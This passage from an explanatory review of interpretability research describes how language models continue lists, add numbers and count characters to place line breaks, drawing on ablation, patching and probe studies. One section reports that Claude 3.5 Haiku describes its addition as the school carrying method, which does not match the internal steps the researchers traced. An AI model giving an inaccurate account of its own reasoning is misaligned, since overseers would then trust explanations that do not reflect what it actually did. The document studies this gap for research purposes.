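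Removing head 9.1 nevertheless reduced the model's performance on months by 43%. This may be because the head represents April's place in the year, and later components turn this into "May". MLP 9 could plausibly do this, since it comes directly after the head and also has access to information about the rest of the list. But Lan and colleagues did not test this conversion, and their ablation can't show which part of the head's output was useful.

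Llama-2-7B has heads with similar attention patterns. Head 5.25 links items only when they are in order, and head 20.17 attends to the latest item. Removing head 20.17 reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

### One "next" operation or several

The evidence favours a set of shared parts over one abstract operation that handles every list. Lan and colleagues tested the GPT-2 circuits on each other's tasks, with everything outside the circuit ablated:

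| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |

The figures show performance relative to the intact model, and can exceed 100% because ablation may remove components that oppose the answer. Either number circuit is enough for months, but the months circuit does much worse on numbers. A circuit for an unrelated task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, scored below zero on all three tasks. The three tasks clearly share components, but number words require some that months don't.

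Lan and colleagues removed the 86 heads in the numerals circuit from Llama-2-7B and asked it for the months of the year. The model stopped at June. When they removed 86 random heads instead, it kept the right order in 47 of 50 attempts. Removing the numerals circuit also disrupted other number tasks, including sequences such as 2, 4, 6. This suggests that the heads do more than move one place along a list.

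Lan and colleagues speculated that the model might turn a month into a number, do the arithmetic, and turn the result back into a month. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of this in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six places around it.

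The researchers tested this by copying part of the last token's activations, near the middle of the network, from one prompt to another. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In the other direction, activations from the August question made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Patches in this direction gave the predicted sum, with or without an extra 100, over 60% of the time and never produced a month. The model also distinguished between sums of 9 and 21 at this location, although both lead to September.

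Much of the addition depended on 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons that mattered for months and weekdays were all among the 28. A circular representation of the answer appeared reliably only several layers later, which suggests that the model uses it after the addition. The conversion back to a month can fail even when the addition succeeds. On questions the model answered incorrectly, such as the month twenty months after October, the patch recovered the right sum in 63% of interventions.

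Swaps between tasks had the predicted effects, which is better evidence for a shared calculation than an overlap between lists of important heads. But the questions specified how far to move, which a list of months does not. A model continuing February, March, April may use the same neurons after working out that the step is one, or it may use a more direct route through a successor head. The researchers studied only forward steps in one model and did not trace how it turns a sum into a month.

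*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes designed for models' wave-like representations of numbers also identified days and months accurately. Because a week has only seven days, the researchers trained each day probe on just six examples and tested it on the seventh. They fitted new probes rather than reusing the number probes, so the result shows that days and numbers are represented in a similar form, but not that they share the same directions.

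*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two models on short strings of letters. After two examples, both could usually change "a b c" to "a b d", replacing the last letter with its successor, but they were much worse at changing "b c d" to "a c d", which replaces the first letter with its predecessor. On this second task, a Gemma model gave the right first letter only 23.6% of the time, although it always gave the right last letter, which didn't need to change. If models had a general operation for moving along a list, one might expect them to move backwards about as easily as forwards.

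This fits the preference for later items that Gould and colleagues found in Pythia's successor head. The comparison isn't perfect, because the backward task also changes a different letter, and text usually lists the alphabet forwards. It is still evidence against a single operation that works equally well in either direction.

A stricter test would check whether the same internal change still works when both the wording and the type of list are different. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) distinguishes between an intervention that works, one that works again on new examples, and one that still works in a different format. The GPT-2 experiments used similar sentence templates for months and numbers, so some of the components shared by the two tasks may depend on the template. The mechanism may also vary between models. *Pattern Selectivity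 is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found that the heads that mattered for continuing sequences differed across three newer models.

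## Addition inside sums, tables and citations

Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to find the month six months after August. Addition is easiest to study in written sums, because researchers can test all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and each pair has one correct answer.

### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Their 18-layer research model does much better on sums with the prefix "calc:", and they kept the prefix for Haiku to compare the two models. Haiku's attribution graph contains features for the last digit of each number, for the number itself and for its approximate size. These features feed two main paths and a third path of intermediate precision.

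One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a lookup-table feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. These numbers are 10 apart, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 without causing a mistake. The estimate also replaces the carrying step that children learn. The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to only 80, but an estimate near 92 already includes most of the 15 that the last digits add.

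### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

To find out what each feature does, the researchers used operand plots, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier used for individual neurons. They ran all 10,000 sums and recorded how active the feature was at the equals sign. They then plotted the results on a 100-by-100 grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. Different kinds of feature produce different shapes:

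| What the feature responds to | Ideal shape on the grid |
|---|---|
| One number ending in 9 | Parallel stripes, ten squares apart |
| A sum near 92 | A broad diagonal band |
| A sum ending in 5 | Thin diagonals, ten squares apart |
| One number ending in 6 and the other in 9 | Separate dots that repeat every ten squares |

Pairs of numbers with the same sum form a diagonal on the plot, as 35+60, 36+59 and 37+58 do. Researchers who saw only a few examples could easily confuse the last two rows, since adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. But 1,000 of the 10,000 sums end in 5, and only 200 of those come from numbers with those endings. For two-digit sums, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active, but it doesn't cover other kinds of text.

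### Why a lookup step is necessary

A feature for sums ending in 5 might seem to make the lookup-table feature unnecessary. But a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers, because it adds up its inputs and is active only if the total passes a threshold. If u(a) is what the first number contributes, v(b) is what the second contributes and c is a constant, the total is

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

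It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms in a different order. Suppose a feature should be active when the sum is exactly 5. It must then be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both totals on the left have to pass the threshold. At least one total on the right must then pass it too, although those sums are 4 and 6. Here is an attempt with invented numbers and a threshold of 0:

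| Sum | From the first number | From the second number | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2+3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1+3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2+4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The feature is correct for the first three sums but wrongly active for 2+4. Other numbers can move the error to 1+3 but can't remove it. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

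An intermediate step solves the problem by detecting particular pairs of final digits. If a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1 and the constant is −1.5, the total is positive only when both are present. A later feature can then combine the results for many such pairs to respond to every sum that ends in 5.

The constraint also applies to the order of the numbers. If a feature only adds up what the two numbers contribute and is active for both 6+9 and 9+6, it must also be active for 6+6 or 9+9. Haiku's feature responds to both orders, so it may also respond to one of those other pairs, or it may depend on earlier features or changes in attention, which the argument leaves out.

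### Reversing one digit at a time

The researchers tested the graph by reversing groups of features. Reversing the last-digit features for either number suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the lookup-table feature, but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for either number's approximate size suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

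The answers are harder to explain. When the researchers reversed the feature for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98, and when they reversed the feature for the 9 in 59, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9+9 ends in 8 and the estimate still put the answer in the nineties, but it wouldn't explain the 91, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

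The explanation for 98 may therefore be a coincidence. Reversing a feature doesn't specify a replacement digit, so the graph doesn't predict the exact new ending. It does predict that the answer will stay roughly the right size, and both answers did. Reversing the lookup-table features spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5, and reversing the later features for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

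To see whether the same connections hold for other sums, Ameisen and colleagues calculated virtual weights. A virtual weight is the part of the graph's weight between two features that doesn't pass through attention, so it is the same on every prompt. Two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. The researchers therefore kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

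Most of the remaining connections made sense when compared with the operand plots. As in the graph for 36+59, features for specific numbers fed lookup-table features, which fed features for sums. The 6-plus-9 feature also directly promoted answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers. The circuit is therefore probably not specific to one sum.

### Addition where no sum is written

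Anthropic's researchers also looked for ordinary text that activated the 6-plus-9 feature. Many passages contained no plus sign, but the next number could still be worked out by adding a 6 and a 9.

One example was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each row gave the start and end of an observation, and earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end of an observation that started at minute 6. The model predicted minute 45, which is 6 plus 39.

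The feature was also active on a table of business figures in which monthly costs reached $26,880 and then $35,820. The researchers describe the column as rising by $8,970 each month, but the increase here is $8,940. Either increase gives a number beginning with 35. The feature may have been active because the model was adding roughly 9 thousand to 26 thousand.

The third kind of passage was a citation to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. The attribution graph contained five features that the researchers had already seen in simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The model apparently combined information about the journal with the same kind of addition it used for 36+59.

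The model could also have memorised the citation, so the researchers tested whether it used the feature. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the answer, but it weakened later features enough to change the predicted year. When the researchers replaced it with the lookup-table feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the answers of 98 and 91, because the researchers chose the replacement and could predict the new last digit from it. But the test covers only one citation and doesn't explain what led the model to add these two numbers.

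### Using 9 without writing it

In all these examples, the model writes the sum as soon as it has found it. In the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", however, the sum 9 is only an intermediate result, and Haiku correctly completes the line with 27.

According to the attribution graph, the features for 4+5 have two opposing effects. By default they promote "9" as the next word. But when other features indicate that the expression also contains a multiplication, the 4+5 features help activate a later circuit that uses the 9 to reach 27. The lookup is the same in both cases, and the context determines how the model uses the result.

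The researchers say this suggests a general strategy. A swap like the one in the citation would test it. For example, replacing the features for 4+5 with those for 4+4 should change the answer to 24.

### The model's account of its method

Haiku's description of how it adds differs from the graph. The researchers asked it for 36+59 in a chat, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. A graph of the answer 95 contained the same kinds of features as before. The description and the graph share only the step in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5.

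Haiku probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations of the school method. It learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, whatever steps produced them. Neither process requires its explanation to match the steps it uses.

This is one explanation of one sum, and models aren't always wrong about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes describe their internal states accurately, though not consistently. It also notes that an accurate description may not come from inspecting those states. For example, a model may call itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training. The textbook answer about carrying could likewise have been correct by luck. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can make explanations faithful,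 and whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it.

### A bag of heuristics or a method

Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that models add without a general procedure. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which represents each number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

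Each of these neurons seems to follow a simple rule. For "226-68=", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. The correct answer, 158, ends up with the highest logit because many neurons each raise it slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

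Researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, with a larger drop on sums that fitted the rule than on other sums. Sums the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than sums it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the mistakes. However, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on the sums it got wrong.

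The classification depends on categories the researchers chose after looking at the plots, and a neuron needed only a 60% match to count. The word "bag" may also understate how organised the process is. Haiku's graph contains many similar heuristics, but they build on one another, with lookups feeding sums. Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with the heuristic account, and they mainly add evidence of this organisation.

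*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for each digit of the answer, working in parallel, even in models that write the whole answer as one token. Haiku's last-digit path fits this account, but Haiku's estimate of the whole sum fits less well. The digits also can't be completely independent, because the tens digit of 36+59 is 8 without a carry and 9 with one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that models do represent carries when they add several numbers. The models' activations form clusters according to the next digit of the answer, and each cluster is subdivided by the incoming carry. Errors were common in the zones between clusters.

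Carries also cause many mistakes in long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Most errors came from misaligning the numbers or mishandling a close carry, where a column adds up to 9, just too little to carry, or 10, just enough. These two causes accounted for 62.9% of errors for GPT-5, 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

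The errors on close carries largely behaved as if they were independent. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, a sum with 20 close carries would come out right about 67% of the time. A model that relies on estimates would be expected to make mistakes in borderline cases, but the answers alone can't show that this is the cause.

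### Symbols, word problems and code

The citation example suggests that models reuse their addition circuits in different kinds of text. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this more systematically in three Llama models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They presented the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified the most important neurons separately for each format.

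The overlap between the formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. When the researchers replaced the activations of the shared neurons with their averages, the model's performance fell sharply. It hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Attention and the earlier layers remained intact throughout, so the shared neurons aren't a complete circuit.

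Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons instead corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest, because the researchers copied activations from the last position in the later half of the network, where the correct answer is already forming. The copied activations may only have carried over an answer computed in the other run. The experiment does show that the later layers can use the same neurons' output in either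 format.

It is less clear whether the neurons do the same job in each format. Of the shared neurons for addition, 53.9% had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 30.6%. A neuron can have several types, and partial agreement was well above chance. Nikankin and colleagues had found that the operations only partly share neurons, with roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation unique to it.

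### One circuit for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues traced addition used in several tasks to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This circuit can add any of the distances they tested, whereas a successor head moves one place along a list. In that layer's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, matter for ordinary sums. Of these, 16 also matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for questions about 24-hour time, such as what time it will be four hours after 18:00. When the researchers switched off all the other neurons in the layer, the model still got 86% of ordinary sums right, compared with 95% before.

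The neurons work with remainders. The model represents a number n partly as a position on several circles, each with its own period T:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 share a position, so the circle gives the last digit. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit ordinary decimal numbers but not a 12-month year or a 7-day week. For 18+4, the neurons with period 2 indicate an even number, and those with periods 5 and 20 each indicate a remainder of 2. Larger periods distinguish 22 from 2 and 42. Small periods help separate the answer from nearby numbers, and removing just the two neurons for odd and even numbers shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

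Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found a similar arrangement in three mid-sized models. They describe numbers as lying on a helix and propose that models add by combining two positions on it, much like moving the hand of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues see Haiku's features as high- and low-precision versions of this method. But some of Haiku's features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, a pattern that repeating circles can't describe.

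These accounts are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. A neuron that responds to one remainder looks like a heuristic on its own, but a group of such neurons can calculate the sum's remainder for one period. One of Llama's neurons also resembles a lookup-table feature, because one part of it responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and another responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1.

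Llama's neurons can combine two numbers like this because they multiply two readings of the residual stream, which avoids the parallelogram constraint. Suppose the first reading is −1 when the first number is 1 and +1 when it is 2, and the second reading is −1 when the second number is 4 and +1 when it is 3. Their product is positive for 1+4 and 2+3, and negative for 1+3 and 2+4. Llama also applies a smoothing function to one reading, but this doesn't change the signs. On the hours task, each reading depended mainly on one number in 17 of the 28 neurons, but this was true of none of them on ordinary sums.

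Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer by training probes on ordinary sums and using them to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, setting the internal sum to 6 in a question about months should produce "June". On average the answers moved to the intended targets, but the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. Steering also largely failed on some questions, including one about which month is three months after January. The circles influence the answer, but so does other information in the model.

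The model's mistakes also fit a method that adds first and then converts the sum to a month or an hour. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the answer fell in the next year. For hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 60.6% when the answer passed midnight. If the model simply moved around a circle of months, there would be no obvious reason for it to make more mistakes when passing December than when passing June.

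The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, but the wording itself greatly affected accuracy. Llama answered 81% of questions about months correctly in the standard form, but only 19% when they were phrased as asking when a pregnant woman would give birth. The same neurons were available in both cases, so much of the difficulty may lie in getting the right numbers to them.

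## Counting characters to decide when to break a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines limited to a fixed number of characters. A model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends, because the line break, or newline, is a token like any other. Unlike the numbers in a written sum, the numbers needed for this prediction don't appear in the prompt. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to break a line.

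In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has used 42, ending with "called", and the next word is "aluminum". Eight characters remain, but the word's eight letters, the space before it and the full stop after it take up ten. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 79%. To predict it, Haiku needs the maximum line width, the number of characters used so far and the length of a word it hasn't written. The input tokens don't include their lengths, so the model has to work out all three.

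The text doesn't include its line width, but each break narrows the possibilities. As an illustration, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped the Gettysburg Address to 40 characters. Its first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and adding "fathers" would have made 42, so the limit must be between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40 characters, and adding the next word, "a", would have made 42, so the limit must be 40 or 41. The researchers did not establish how close Haiku comes to this ideal reasoning. But when they wrapped varied prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

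The attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt suggested three steps:

1. The model adds up token lengths to get the number of characters in the current line and the width of the previous one.
2. It compares the two to estimate how many characters remain.
3. It compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding contains information about its length, and Haiku's first layer has features for short, medium and long words. Attention heads then combine the lengths. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that simply attended to every token in the line would produce an average length, not a total. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple design that avoids this. The head gives each token since the last newline a fixed share of its attention, for example 5%, and leaves the rest on the newline. If the newline contributes nothing and each other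 token contributes its length, then tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters produce

0.05 × (4 + 6 + 3) = 0.65

The output grows in proportion to the character count, but after 20 tokens the head has no attention left to give.

Haiku's heads are cruder than this and work as a group. Each one attends to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens. During that time it promotes counts of 5 to 20, because so few tokens rarely contain more than 20 characters. When it has stopped attending to the newline, about eight tokens must have passed, so it promotes a count of about 40. It then lowers this count if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

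Other heads make similar estimates at different distances from the newline, and the model adds them together. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. Including the second layer's heads, which refine the first layer's estimate, brings the total to 11 heads and the R² to 0.97. This analysis excludes the MLPs because attention affected the count about four times as much.

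Haiku seems to calculate the line width in a similar way, using a partly different set of heads. At each newline, it represents the number of characters since the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest, or give more weight to recent ones.

### Ten features along a curve

The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the cross-layer transcoder, and found ten features that respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. At "called", where the count is 42, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 and another roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the features distinguish 10 from 20 more sharply than 110 from 120.

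The features' overlapping ranges suggested that they marked points along something continuous. To find its shape, the researchers averaged the residual stream in an early layer for every character count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation. In those six dimensions, the 150 averages form a single twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. A point's position along the curve gives the count. Such a curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because one number is enough to locate a point on it, even though it bends through six dimensions.

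Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses this curve. In the first, the researchers removed the curve's main directions from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The result shows that the curve's directions matter for line breaks in particular, but not that they represent a character count.

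The second experiment gave the model a false count. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

a_patched = a_original − μ_42 + μ_c

The substitution covered three early layers at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt. With a substituted count of 30 characters, for example, ten more would fit easily, so the model should write the word. Changing only the six directions altered whether Haiku broke the line. This is better evidence than the ablation because the substituted count determines what the model should do, although the experiment covers a single prompt.

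### Why a curve works better than a line or 150 directions

A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. This is consistent with a simpler design, in which the model represents the count along one straight direction, with larger counts further out. The result doesn't rule out a curve, though, because a linear probe would also score well on one that moves steadily in one direction while turning in others.

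Neighbouring counts would be hard to separate on a straight line. If every neighbouring pair, such as 42 and 43, must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be very long. Each layer also rescales the residual stream before reading it, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. On a curve, vectors of similar length can represent all the counts by pointing in different directions.

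The model also has to compare the character count with the line width. The two are stored at different tokens, so an attention head has to compare them by multiplying a query by a key. If each quantity were represented along a straight line, the score would be their product. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would then get the same score, 2,250, as a count of 25 on a 90-character line, even though the first has 5 characters left and the second has 65.

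A circle shows how a curve solves this. Suppose each character corresponds to 2° of rotation, and the head turns the count by a further 10°, or five characters. For a count i and a width k, the score is

score(i, k) = cos(2°·(i + 5 − k))

The score is highest when the count is five below the width, whatever the width is. For the 50-character line it is cos(0°) = 1, and for the 90-character line it is cos(−120°) = −0.5. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but the researchers found that the model's attention heads can shift the curve along itself in much the same way.

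At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This would use 150 dimensions for one quantity, leaving fewer for everything else the model has to represent. It would also make 42 and 43 no more alike than 42 and 142, so a small error in the estimate would change the representation as much as a large one.

Representing character counts in only six dimensions affects how similar their vectors are. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those somewhat further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further apart still are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. Ringing appears whenever many ordered points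 have to fit into a few dimensions while remaining distinguishable, so it doesn't need an explanation specific to language.

### Heads that detect the edge

The researchers found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the two curves. Before a boundary head's query and key weights transform them, the vectors for a count and the matching width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the maximum is close to 1, and it occurs where the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. The boundary head's alignment makes it attend strongly to the previous newline as a line nears its end, which signals that the edge is close.

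Because the analysis uses the head's weights, it applies to every width the probes cover, not just the 50-character example. The attribution graph doesn't show why the head attends to the newline, so the researchers also used QK attributions to find out. The strongest attribution was between a feature for a count of 35 to 50 characters and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

One boundary head isn't enough to track how many characters remain in a line, because the output of one head was about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, while the outputs of two other heads in the same layer change most at 10 to 20 and 5 to 15. Adding the three outputs gives a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly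 predicted that there were others, because a single head's output was too close to a straight line to produce this curve.

They repeated the ablation and substitution experiments on these two dimensions. Removing the dimensions again mainly harmed newline prediction, and changing the estimate of the remaining space changed the probability of a line break in the "aluminum" prompt.

### Whether the next word fits

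Whether to break the line depends on the length of the next word as well as the space left. With eight characters remaining, "tin" would fit but "aluminum" wouldn't. The most influential feature in the graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. It promotes the newline and suppresses "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that detects the approaching edge and one that promotes "aluminum". The model must therefore represent the word before deciding whether to write it now or after a break. Other features suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

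Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors therefore keeps both values readable. The line should break if

length of next word − characters remaining > 0

For "aluminum", this is 10 − 8 = 2. A later component can check the condition with one weighted sum and a threshold. This is easier than detecting that two digits add up to exactly 5, which needed a lookup step, because here every value above the threshold leads to the same answer.

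The researchers took the flat boundary that separates the two cases in the averaged activations and applied it to real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. Some errors occurred because the method used the length of the word that actually followed, even if Haiku had expected a different one.

The account is less complete when several next words are likely. A model could in principle take the probability of every word that is too long to fit and transfer it to the newline. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line differed considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open how Haiku handles words of more than one token.

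Haiku has features for how much space was left when a line broke, which can help it predict the next word. The first line of the Gettysburg example stops six characters short of the limit, so the word after the break must have at least six letters, as "fathers" does.

### Strings that mislead the counter

The researchers also looked for ordinary text that would make the counting heads fail. Some of these heads usually attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of changes to computer code they attend to "@@" instead. There, "@@" marks the start of a passage, so it can be a sensible place to start counting.

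When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to both the string and the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. The string also misled Haiku when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was longer. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another.

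They then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline, but a newline remained the top prediction. A few disrupted this prediction substantially, and most of these were also associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to have a larger effect.

This is a useful check because the researchers changed only the text, so the activations stayed within the range that real input produces. But the correlation doesn't show that distracted heads account for the whole effect, since a stray piece of code can also change what kind of document the model predicts.

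### Two descriptions of the same count

The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. Each feature's direction marks a point near the curve, and the two or three features active at any moment locate the count between those points. The sum of the features, weighted by their activations, closely reproduces the average activation for each of the 150 counts, though the reconstructed curve has slight kinks near each feature.

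The next step is simpler to describe in terms of geometry, where a boundary head performs one rotation. In terms of features, the head is a table of weights, which would have 100 entries if there were ten features for the count and ten for the width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of describing it with features a "complexity tax".

The researchers trained dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each. This is some evidence against the worry that the choice of ten features is arbitrary and that a larger dictionary would just divide the curve into smaller pieces. They did find some splitting, with three features that covered roughly the same counts, but one was more active on wide lines and another was most active near the edge.

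The geometric description is simpler, but the researchers found it later. They first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether features were necessary, and made little progress. They had not separated the count from the width, so they trained probes on quantities that mixed the token's position with the line's width. They also didn't expect the width to be represented only at newlines, and they began with probes for a single straight direction.

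The graph showed which quantities to look for and at which tokens, but the features were still hard to interpret. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their differences became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped to known widths. Knowing what a task requires is therefore a weaker guide here than in the Dallas example. The model obviously needed some kind of count, but it was not obvious where or in what form the count would be stored.

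### The curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in models whose weights are public. They wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where a break was due. They also trained linear probes to read the character count at each layer:

| Model | Breaks predicted | Best probe's R² | Layer of best probe |
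|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |

In all four models, the average activations formed smooth, ordered curves, and three directions accounted for more than 90% of the variation between the averages. Sinii and Balagansky also found features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B that were active over limited ranges of the count, as in Haiku. Automatic descriptions of these features often did not capture their role.

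Haiku's count features are in its first layers, but the best probe for the count was after the first two layers in every open model tested. The open models' curves also have most of their structure in three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku.

Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data, particularly how much formatted text it contains, matters more for this task than model size. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m.

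How well a probe reads the count is also a poor guide to how well the model predicts line breaks. The count was slightly easier to read in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, which predicted far more breaks. In Gemma-3-4B the best probe reached only 0.49, although models in that family predicted 64% to 75% of the breaks. To predict a break, a model also needs the line width and the length of the next word, and it may represent the count in a form that a linear probe reads badly. Sinii and Balagansky acknowledge that their results are correlations. They used only one width, so they can't show how the curves change with width.

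In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, where they found a helix in three directions at layer 5. Removing those directions sharply increased the model's errors at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

They then asked whether a cleaner helix would improve the model. They trained one copy of Llama to predict line breaks, and another only to move its internal count closer to an ideal helix, with no training on its answers. The error is the average number of characters by which a break missed the right place, for widths up to 300:

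| Version of Llama | Error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
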